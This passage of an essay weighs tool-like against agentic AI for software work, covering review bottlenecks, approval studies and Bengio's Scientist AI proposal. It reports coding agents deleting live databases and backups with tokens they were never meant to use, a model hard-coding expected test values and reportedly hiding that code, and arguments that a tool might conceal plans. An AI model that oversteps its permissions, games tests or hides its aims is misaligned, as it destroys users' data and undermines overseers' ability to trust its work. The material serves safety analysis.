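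PocketOS had created the token for a limited purpose, such as managing web addresses, but the token gave almost unrestricted access. Gizmochina reports that the backups were on the same volume, so they were lost too, and the latest usable copy was about three months old. According to Claw Times, the founder later said the company had recovered the data, but the disruption lasted about 30 hours.

Another loss happened during a server migration in early 2026. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the live servers and backups of Alexey Grigorev's websites, erasing two and a half years of data. It did this through Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers on command. The OECD's summary, which is AI-generated, attributes the loss to overreliance on the agent and insufficient safeguards.

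These agents did the damage because they had authority to delete live data, which the work at Replit and PocketOS didn't require. At PocketOS, letting the model choose its steps also contributed, since a fixed pipeline for repairing a test login probably wouldn't have searched unrelated files for a token. Requiring a person to approve each deletion might have helped, provided that person hadn't started approving requests out of habit.

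Separating databases, as Replit did, is more reliable than telling an agent to be careful, because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions. Keeping backups where the agent's passwords don't give access limits the damage if the separation fails. Agents under test also reached outside systems in several incidents in 2026, so sandboxes need the same precautions. A hosting company could also wait a day before carrying out a request to delete a database. The delay would rarely prolong an outage, since engineers seldom need to delete a whole database to end one.

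## What human approval costs and what it catches

Karnofsky's tool displays a plan, whereas an agent would execute it. This difference protects people only if someone examines the plan. That review takes time, and it becomes a larger share of the work as models write code faster.

### The person as the slowest step

Gwern expects competition to push companies to remove the human approver. When a company speeds up some steps of a process, the other steps take up more of the total time, so each further improvement gains less. In his example, a human overseer causes half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions. Making the program faster can therefore at most double the firm's trading speed, while a rival without an overseer can exceed that limit. Gwern also thinks people want results more than advice. Drivers ask Google Maps for a route because they want to arrive, and they would rather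 not drive at all.

The rule behind the trading example is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design:

```
speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 - r)/s)
```

Here *r* is the share of the original time spent on review, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes everything else. Suppose a job took 100 hours, including 25 hours of review, and AI makes the rest ten times faster. The job now takes 25 hours of review and 7.5 hours of other work, which is about 3.1 times faster overall. Even if the other work took no time, the job would be only 4 times faster.

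A quarter of working time is a plausible share for people who review a lot. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company who had recently commented on other people's code. The median developer reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week. In a 40-hour week that is 15 to 25 per cent, which limits the overall speedup to between 4 and 6.7 times, assuming AI could speed up all their other work, including meetings.

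To reach even 3.1, people would have to put the time they save into reviewing. Review takes up 25 of the remaining 32.5 hours, or 77 per cent, and a team that doesn't reorganise that much will gain less.

The formula is a stronger argument for giving a system authority to act than for letting a model choose its steps. If a fixed pipeline and an agent loop produce the same patch, a person has the same amount to read. The agent saves review time only if its changes can take effect without approval, or if someone would otherwise have to direct every step.

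### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

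Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Part of that increase reflected company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company coped mostly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Among pull requests of similar size, those written with AI took about 20 per cent longer to merge after their first human review.

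The company achieved this doubling by letting work bypass its reviewers, as Gwern predicted. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, so the skipped reviews might have caught few serious faults. However, automated review was expanding at the same time, and counting reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so its gains were probably larger than most companies could expect.

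In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang asked how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, supervised agents and unattended agents 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

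| Output | Multiple of its earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last figure leaves out unattended agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which AI output is useless until somebody reviews it. If AI produces *a* units of work, and people spend *h* hours reviewing at φ units per hour, the usable output is the smaller of *a* and φ*h*. Each later stage, such as turning pull requests into a release, combines the output of the stage before with more human effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and that effort stays the same, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

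```
(θ × A^ρ + 1 - θ)^(1/ρ),  where ρ = (σ - 1)/σ
```

Here θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily more code can replace human effort. When σ is 0.5, this is Amdahl's formula with θ = 1 − *r* and *A* = *s*. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means human effort limits output more than it does in Amdahl's formula. With θ at 0.75, ten times as much code multiplies the later stage's output by only 1.6, compared with 3.1 under Amdahl's formula, and code beyond that adds almost nothing.

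This is less direct evidence about review than the company's records, because a release also depends on design, testing and a decision that the product is ready, and agents may write longer code for the same purpose. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no growth in the total use of apps during their first three months. Some of this software may have lacked users.

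Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to be enough. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up. Policies on human review range from StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents, which forbid it, to the Debian project's guidelines, which require it for every change.

### What reviewers notice and miss

A slow reviewer may still be worth having if they catch enough faults. Gwern doubts that human reviewers will catch enough for much longer. He gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters originally chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

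Code reviewers missed many faults even before AI wrote much of the code. In an experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects. About half found each defect, but only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. A file's position in the change affected whether reviewers found one of the defects, although most participants didn't think it had.

Code review often misses bugs but still seems to help. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites one study in which 54 to 56 per cent of reviews missed bugs, and another in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. The second finding is a correlation, and the unreviewed changes may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

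Wide-ranging changes are harder to review. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught security defects with reviews that missed them. The best predictor of a miss was the number of directories the change touched, which can reach the hundreds in a migration.

People also disagree about whether machine-written patches are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements per patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches, or 62.4 per cent. None of the developers maintained the projects, and maintainers might have agreed more often. But a company whose AI writes most of its code may also end up with reviewers who don't know that code well.

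### Approving every step or one finished patch

The best figures on approval come from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so these high rates don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic therefore tested people with clearly dangerous commands. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request in each session with such a command. The testers weren't told that the study was about their approvals. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

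Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only six that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. The other 110 would have got past both.

These figures probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own systems, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. In a smaller test of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

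Claude Code's auto mode is a fixed pipeline, not an agent, with the authority to allow or block actions. Fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading files, a quick model call screens the rest, and a slower call re-examines whatever the first call flags. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Gwern's prediction is coming true for individual commands, but a tool-like check has taken over much of the approving.

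If an agent needs 80 steps to fix the online shop's refund fault, a programmer who has to approve each step answers 80 requests, nearly always with yes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry.

An approval request may also give the user too little information to judge a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports of mishandled files it examined, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the command would do.

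Even if she understands every command, a series of steps that each look harmless can together cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem. For example, the agent might copy some real orders into a test file, compress the folder and then upload it to a public site as part of a bug report. She couldn't tell from the last request that the folder contains customers' addresses.

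If she approves only the finished patch, she makes one decision and can see how the edits fit together. She may notice that two files now subtract the same tax. But the patch wouldn't show that the agent had uploaded customers' addresses while writing it, and rejecting the patch wouldn't undo the upload. She also has to stay attentive through the whole patch, and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change.

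Approving each step can prevent harm during the work, but people do it badly. A sandbox with no internet access and no real customer data prevents most of that harm without anyone's approval, so the programmer can save her attention for reviewing the patch. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans and 3 per cent of its requests to approve individual steps. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted something different, not because it was dangerous.

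### Checks that can replace reading

Defenders of tool-like AI can reply that nobody has to read every line. If automatic checks halved the review time in the 100-hour job from 25 hours to 12.5, the job would take 20 hours, including 7.5 hours of other work. That would make it five times faster, which a faster model alone could not achieve while review still took 25 hours.

Refactoring and migration have the best check, which is comparing the new program with the old one. A script can send a million past orders through both versions of the shop's tax calculation code and list every difference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that such tests exposed errors in several patches that researchers had accepted as correct. Running the comparison doesn't require an agent, but an agent may think of unusual inputs, as the verifying agents did in *SWE Refactor Bench*.

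A bug fix has to change the program's behaviour, so the old version can't show whether the new behaviour is right. A test that reproduces the bug helps, but a patch can pass it and still be wrong. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model labelled 219 of 504 patches that passed such tests as invalid, for example because they didn't address the cause of the bug. Some of those judgements were mistaken. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* describes patches that passed every test by changing when the faulty part of a compiler runs instead of repairing it.

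A proof can show that a program follows a rule for every possible input. Somebody first writes an exact specification, such as a rule that a refund must equal the price paid for the returned items plus the tax on them. A person or a model then writes the proof, and an ordinary program checks each step. The reviewer has to read the specification but not the proof. An agent may be useful for finding the proof, because it can use each failed attempt to choose the next, but it can work in a sandbox without authority to change anything outside it. Most software has no specification this exact, and nobody can write one for whether a checkout page is pleasant to use.

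Smaller patches are easier for people to review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that reviewers are more likely to miss important changes when a pull request mixes unrelated tasks. If the edits in a migration are independent, a script can divide them by directory or owner. A redesign is harder to split because a reviewer may not be able to judge one part without the others. In either case, splitting the work doesn't reduce the total amount of code to review.

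A model can also do some of the reading, but it catches some bugs much more reliably than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports experiments in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five functions. They caught some bugs every time and others never, depending largely on how clearly the code showed its purpose. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, even though it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A scaffold could send every patch with such a comment to a person, whatever the model's verdict, though this would cause some false alarms.

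The table shows which checks suit which tasks.

| Task | Main check | Does the check need an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical refactoring | Compiler, existing tests and comparison with the old program | No |
| Migration | Comparison with the old program | Not to run it, but an agent can suggest inputs |
| Bug fix | A test that reproduces the bug, plus existing tests | Not to run them, but an agent may help write the new test |
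| Calculation with an exact specification | Proof | Not to check it, but an agent may help find it |
| New feature or redesign | A person's judgement, with tests for the parts people can specify | No |

None of these checks shows whether programmers will find the code easy to change next year, which is a large part of what reviewers assess. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study of two open-source projects in which 75 per cent of the more than 1,400 changes that reviewers prompted concerned maintainability. A company that replaces human review with tests may therefore keep its software working while the code gradually becomes harder for people to understand, which would slow any later review.

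## Building software systems around a model that is not an agent

Sandboxes, tests and reviews limit the damage a system can do, whatever model it contains. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues instead propose training a model that only estimates probabilities and leaving every action to ordinary code around it. "Agentic" can mean choosing steps, having authority to act or pursuing goals, and their model would do none of these. The complete system could still act and choose each step based on the last result.

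### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would generate theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to help human scientists, check actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. Bengio and colleagues also argued that its predictions could guide the design of experiments without an agent trained by trial and error. If so, it could also help with software, where much of an agent's work is deciding what to test next.

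Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the idea into mathematical form in July 2026. The central part is a predictor, which takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns Q(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. For the online shop, *y* might be "the refund tests pass" and *x* might be the repository with a proposed patch. Training moves the estimate towards

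```
P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)
```

D_n is a fixed set of *n* training records. P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assumed before seeing any records, and it might favour simple explanations. P_n, the Bayesian posterior, combines the prior with the records. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates P_n, so an honest predictor can still be wrong when the records are poor.

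The training text needs sorting first, so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, describes the sorting in *The Case for Scientist AI*. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results count as facts, and everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. A test log from the shop would be a fact, but a comment in its code, such as "this function never returns a negative refund", would become a record that a developer wrote those words, and the predictor would have to estimate whether they are true.

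A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that help answer a question, much as a proof sketch helps someone judge a theorem. For the refund patch, one such statement might be "the tests include an order with a discount". The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements.

No current coding model qualifies as such a predictor, even inside a fixed pipeline. An ordinary pre-trained language model has learned from unsorted text, so Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from one, although they suggest experiments that would.

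### Training that ignores consequences

The most important rule is that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Suppose the predictor gives a new release an 80 per cent chance of failing, and the shop cancels the release. Training must not reward the predictor for the cancellation or for any loss the shop avoided. The developers also must not choose between two saved versions of the predictor by checking which one led to better decisions.

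The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action. The question "How likely are wrong refunds if the shop releases this patch?" treats the release as an intervention, written do(release). If the shop releases the patch, the result can enter a larger dataset for a later training run as an ordinary record, but it doesn't feed back into the current run.

Forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If reviewers see a forecast that a patch has a 90 per cent chance of approval, they may approve it because of the forecast, while a forecast of 20 per cent might have discouraged them from approving it. Either forecast could then turn out to be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the scaffold, which must use a rule that people have written and can inspect.

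They use a simple example to show what their formal condition, consequence-invariance, rules out. A counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that preferred +5 could publish forecasts that pushed the counter right when it was below 5 and left when it was above. But the prior stays the same when left and right are swapped. A predictor that meets the condition must therefore pull towards −5 as much as towards +5, so it can't steer the counter to +5 from both sides. The condition doesn't prevent steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

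Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, but they don't require it of every predictor the process produces, because a half-trained predictor will make uneven mistakes. They acknowledge that the symmetry would be hard to check from outside.

### The guardrail

The scaffold uses the same predictor as a guardrail. People first describe a harmful event H, such as "a customer receives the wrong refund". Before releasing an answer, the scaffold calculates

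```
rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release)) - logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))
```

where *c* is the context and logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The scaffold withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold α. For example, if releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the rise is about 0.69, and a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

The guardrail can check actions in the same way, but people have to specify a safe default to compare them with. Doing nothing is usually safe when the action is an edit in a sandbox, but during an outage it may lose the shop every sale, so a different default would be needed.

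A limit on the risk from each action also doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a migration makes 1,000 edits, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01, far below the threshold. If these increases add up, they raise the odds of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 to 1 in favour. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use, and they have to assume that even a perfectly honest predictor would keep the system within it.

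### What the safety bound covers

A guardrail fails if its own predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of H above the limit for the whole period. Their main theorem is

```
probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

To define R, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by how far they are from the honest target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, counting those that random initialisation could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all the bands, which is the overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that chance would be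 at most one in a million.

How much reassurance the theorem gives therefore depends on R and C, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They use this calculation only to illustrate scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but they couldn't confirm it on their own.

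Many software disasters need no coordination. The agent that wiped PocketOS's live database did it with one deletion. The theorem covers harms that take many mistakes or very large ones, but not errors caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor could meet the theorem's conditions and still underestimate the danger of one unusual command.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to search files or run code when the result helps to answer the current question, but they leave the design of an agent with software tools to future work. They also say that training the predictor on the results of its own actions "leaves the setting analyzed here". But developers now train many coding models this way, by letting them try repairs and rewarding the repairs that work.

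### An illustration: migrating one repository

Suppose the online shop wants to move its stock-control program, 300 files of C, to Rust. The following design is an illustration and not a system that anyone has built:

```
repeat until every check passes and no C remains:
    candidates = prepared actions + edits from a generator
    for each candidate:
        benefit = Q("more checks will pass" | repository, logs, do(candidate))
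        rise    = increase in the log-odds of harm, compared with doing nothing
    discard every candidate whose rise is α or more
    if none is left: stop and ask a person
    run the candidate with the highest benefit in a sandbox
    add the output to the logs
```

The shop's programmers would ask the predictor questions with checkable answers, such as whether an edit will compile, which function should free a piece of memory, or whether the two versions would print the same total for a given order. The scaffold supplies the candidates, compares their scores, runs the one with the best score and determines when to stop. It chooses each step by applying rules that people wrote to the model's scores.

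The predictor returns numbers, so the Rust code must come from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor could in principle write text by estimating, one word fragment at a time, how the text would continue. This would produce the code a programmer would probably write, including mistakes. Alternatively, the scaffold could get its edits from an ordinary coding model and use the predictor only to judge them. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes this arrangement as a generator paired with a neutral estimator that checks its output. But the coding model could have the goals that the design is meant to avoid, and the system would depend on the predictor to notice. Bengio told reporters at LawZero's launch that the guardrail has to be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue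 systems attempting to deceive humans*.

The weakest point is the line about benefit, because honest predictions don't protect a team from a badly written goal. Deleting a test that always fails could raise the share of checks that pass, and a perfectly honest predictor would predict this. If the programmers had written the rule in terms of that share, the scaffold would delete the test. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, thirty runs passed every behavioural check without completing the migration, so the stopping rule also has to check for leftover C code.

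The system would probably stall on redesign, because the first twenty edits towards a new structure may break the build, and a scaffold that always picks the largest immediate improvement would never start. The programmers could instead ask the predictor about a longer period, such as whether the migration would be finished within a week if the redesign began now. The predictor would then have to forecast everything the scaffold will do in the meantime. Or the generator could propose a complete plan, but that is much of what an agent does.

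The system would also learn slowly and take a lot of compute to run. The scaffold can use the logs from one failed attempt in its next query, but the developers can't reward the predictor for attempts that succeed. With 50 candidates at each step, the scaffold queries the predictor about 100 times before each action, or about 200,000 times over 2,000 steps.

Nobody seems to have published a working Scientist AI or a test of one by late 2026. LawZero's list of publications in late November contained the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity, but the list is incomplete because it omitted the July paper. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building. LawZero now has more money for the work. BetaKit's *Yoshua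 Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the funding, in Canadian dollars, will pay for researchers and computing. Until there is a system to test, nobody can compare the design with the pipelines and agents that already migrate software.

### A tool in a loop

Tallinn warned about a "master" program that carries out whatever a tool recommends, and the scaffold in the illustration is a more careful version of that program. Yudkowsky gave the same warning about a system that only plans, calling it "one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing".

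The objection is right about the complete system. The illustrated scaffold is agentic in all three senses because it chooses each step based on the last result, has authority to run those steps, and picks the candidate with the best predicted outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic when its predictor isn't, but they argue that the goal is then in code that people can read and change, instead of hidden in the model's trained weights.

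The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes Yudkowsky's remark in his report *Scheming AIs*, replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous. A powerful system that someone could misuse doesn't raise all the same worries as one that is already pursuing a harmful goal. If someone stops the shop's scaffold, the predictor has no reason to prevent it, whereas a model with a goal of its own might.

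Under Eric Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services, people would combine separate systems that each do a limited job, as needed, instead of using one general agent. In a migration, one service might find references, another translate files, and a third compare the old and new programs. Google's and Bloomberg's migration pipelines resemble this on a small scale.

*The Strong Tools Hypothesis*, an unsigned online essay, asks whether parts with little agency could combine into a highly agentic system, and notes that coordinating them may require agency. The software results suggest that whether it does depends on the job. Google's engineers could specify the coordination in advance, but Sumner had to keep revising it during the Bun port. A model in his place would have been an agent, even if the services under it were limited.

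### Would a tool recommend an agent?

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that tool-like AI would lead people to agents even without a loop. When someone asks such a system for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. The best plan for almost any goal may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might just have people consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

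A commenter replied that people could give the tool a limited task, and that an AI told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that makes them forever. Someone answered in the same thread that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be to build an agent. Another comment defending the argument conceded that the real question was how far such a simple example applies to actual systems.

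In software, the recommendation to use an agent might be good advice. If a company asked a chat model for the cheapest way to convert 3,000 test files, the model might recommend a coding agent, and Asana's two-week migration suggests it could be right. The model could reach that answer by estimating costs correctly, as an honest predictor would, without any drive to become an agent.

Armstrong also suggested that a tool might hide this part of its plan if its preferences gave it a reason to. This is a more serious worry, and training without regard to consequences is meant to remove it. But such training wouldn't stop people from following a recommendation the tool made openly. One commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more agentic when each small addition seems like a good idea. The scaffold's designers can forbid it to change its own permissions, but competition gives companies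 reasons to relax such rules.

### Does hard work require goal-directed search?

A deeper objection is that the danger comes from searching for plans that work, no matter which part of the system carries them out. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, made this objection in 2022 in *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. They imagine asking a question-answering AI for a plan to cure cancer. The number of possible plans is enormous, and most would fail. Many that would work involve acquiring money, computers or influence, because these help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, since a plan has to meet many extra conditions to respect everything people value.

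Reading the plans before acting on them may not help, because the reader might not be able to tell a good plan from a harmful one, and might have to reject a great many before reaching a good one. Training the AI to produce plans that seem reasonable could make the harmful ones harder to spot.

One commenter tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. Chess programs search through moves and evaluate the results without seizing power. If the argument fails for chess but holds for taking over the galaxy, its proponents need to explain which tasks it covers and why. Others answered that a sufficiently powerful AI might win at chess by drugging its opponent. The commenter replied that this was irrelevant because the question was how agentic the *first* AI able to do a task would have to be.

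Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is hard but isolated, whereas founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves many other people. By that standard, migrating a repository in a sandbox is much closer to mathematics, because the possible actions are mostly edits to files, and money or influence wouldn't help the new program match the old one.

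However, the isolation has to be real. The copied fixes and forged packages on SWE-Bench Pro are small examples of Raemon's point that a search for anything that scores well will find solutions nobody wanted. The objection is stronger for diagnosing a live outage, which is less isolated than a migration.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that developers can't make an AI docile by wanting it to be, because they grow it through training instead of designing its behaviour. They expect training that makes AIs more effective to make them more driven too. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values directly instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it also hid this code in other files.

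That is good evidence that training for results can teach a model to cheat. It is weaker evidence about a predictor that never receives rewards for results, which is the case Bengio and colleagues consider. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that no such predictor will be good enough at hard problems to matter. Nobody can settle that yet because no such predictor exists.

### Short-term goals

Carlsmith takes a middle position, in which the model may have goals, but only short-term ones. He thinks much AI safety research needs no more than such a model. His examples include finding bugs in a codebase, running short experiments, testing security and writing papers under supervision. A model could learn such tasks from rewards given soon after each piece of work.

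Even a long project may not need a model with a long-term goal. In one example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. An AI suggests steps one at a time, choosing each one only for its immediate reward. If the person can recognise a good step, the AI earns the most reward by suggesting good steps, and together they may reach a goal she couldn't have reached alone.

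The example depends on solutions being easier to check than to invent, which is often true in software. A programmer may not know how to restructure the delivery code, but she can check whether a proposed change compiles, passes hidden tests and makes the next change simpler. The Bun port worked somewhat like this. Sumner kept the long-term plan and copies of Claude did short jobs, although his account doesn't show that the model had only short-term goals.

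Carlsmith grants that the most important tasks may be too hard for anyone to check, and that developers may be unable to control which goals a model learns. He also grants that people could easily turn a capable short-term system into a long-term one, and that companies may find it more profitable to train for long-term results from the start. But he thinks a failure of checking would be less dangerous with short-term goals. A model with short-term goals that can fool its supervisor would produce plans that look good but don't work, whereas a model with long-term goals might produce plans for gaining power. In a repository, the first kind of failure would be bad but familiar, like a patch that pleases the reviewer and breaks in production.

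### Choosing steps and training on results

Two different risks run through these arguments. A model that chooses its own steps may take one that nobody foresaw, such as searching unrelated files for an access token. A model trained on results may learn to get those results in ways that nobody wanted. Developers can combine either kind of training with either arrangement:

| | Fixed code chooses the steps | The model chooses the steps |
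|---|---|---|
| **Training rewards results** | Nemotron-Cascade in the Agentless pipeline | A coding agent trained on whether its patches pass tests |
| **Training ignores results** | A Scientist AI answering a prepared list of questions (not built) | A Scientist AI in a loop that runs the command it rates highest (not built) |

In the bottom right cell, the scaffold supplies the goal and the model's ratings determine each step, so the system still carries the first risk.

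The software evidence is mainly about letting the model choose its own steps. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues ran the same model, with the same training, in a pipeline and in an agent loop. Their results show how much choosing the steps adds to the work the model can do. The losses of live data show the harm that can result when a model that chooses its own steps also has the authority to delete things.

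Fixed steps protect much less against bad habits that a model learned from its rewards in training. A pipeline that never lets the model run a command still accepts the model's code, and the model can hard-code the expected test values in a single answer. Hidden tests and comparisons with the old program are better defences, and they work equally well for agents.

To measure how training affects results, researchers would have to keep the arrangement the same and vary the training. They could run two models of similar ability in the same pipeline, only one of which had learned from test results, and count how often each cheated. None of the comparisons of pipelines and agents on bug fixing, migration or live operations did this.

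The period over which training rewards results probably matters too. Rewarding a model for one patch that passes its tests does little to teach it to plan ahead. A reward at the end of a hundred steps can teach it to accept early losses for later gains, and a reward based on a company's yearly profits would teach it to plan over a much longer period. Bengio's rule excludes all three, whereas Carlsmith worries more as the period gets longer. A team that agrees with Carlsmith could use existing coding models for short jobs with good checks, but a team that insists on Bengio's rule has no model to use yet.
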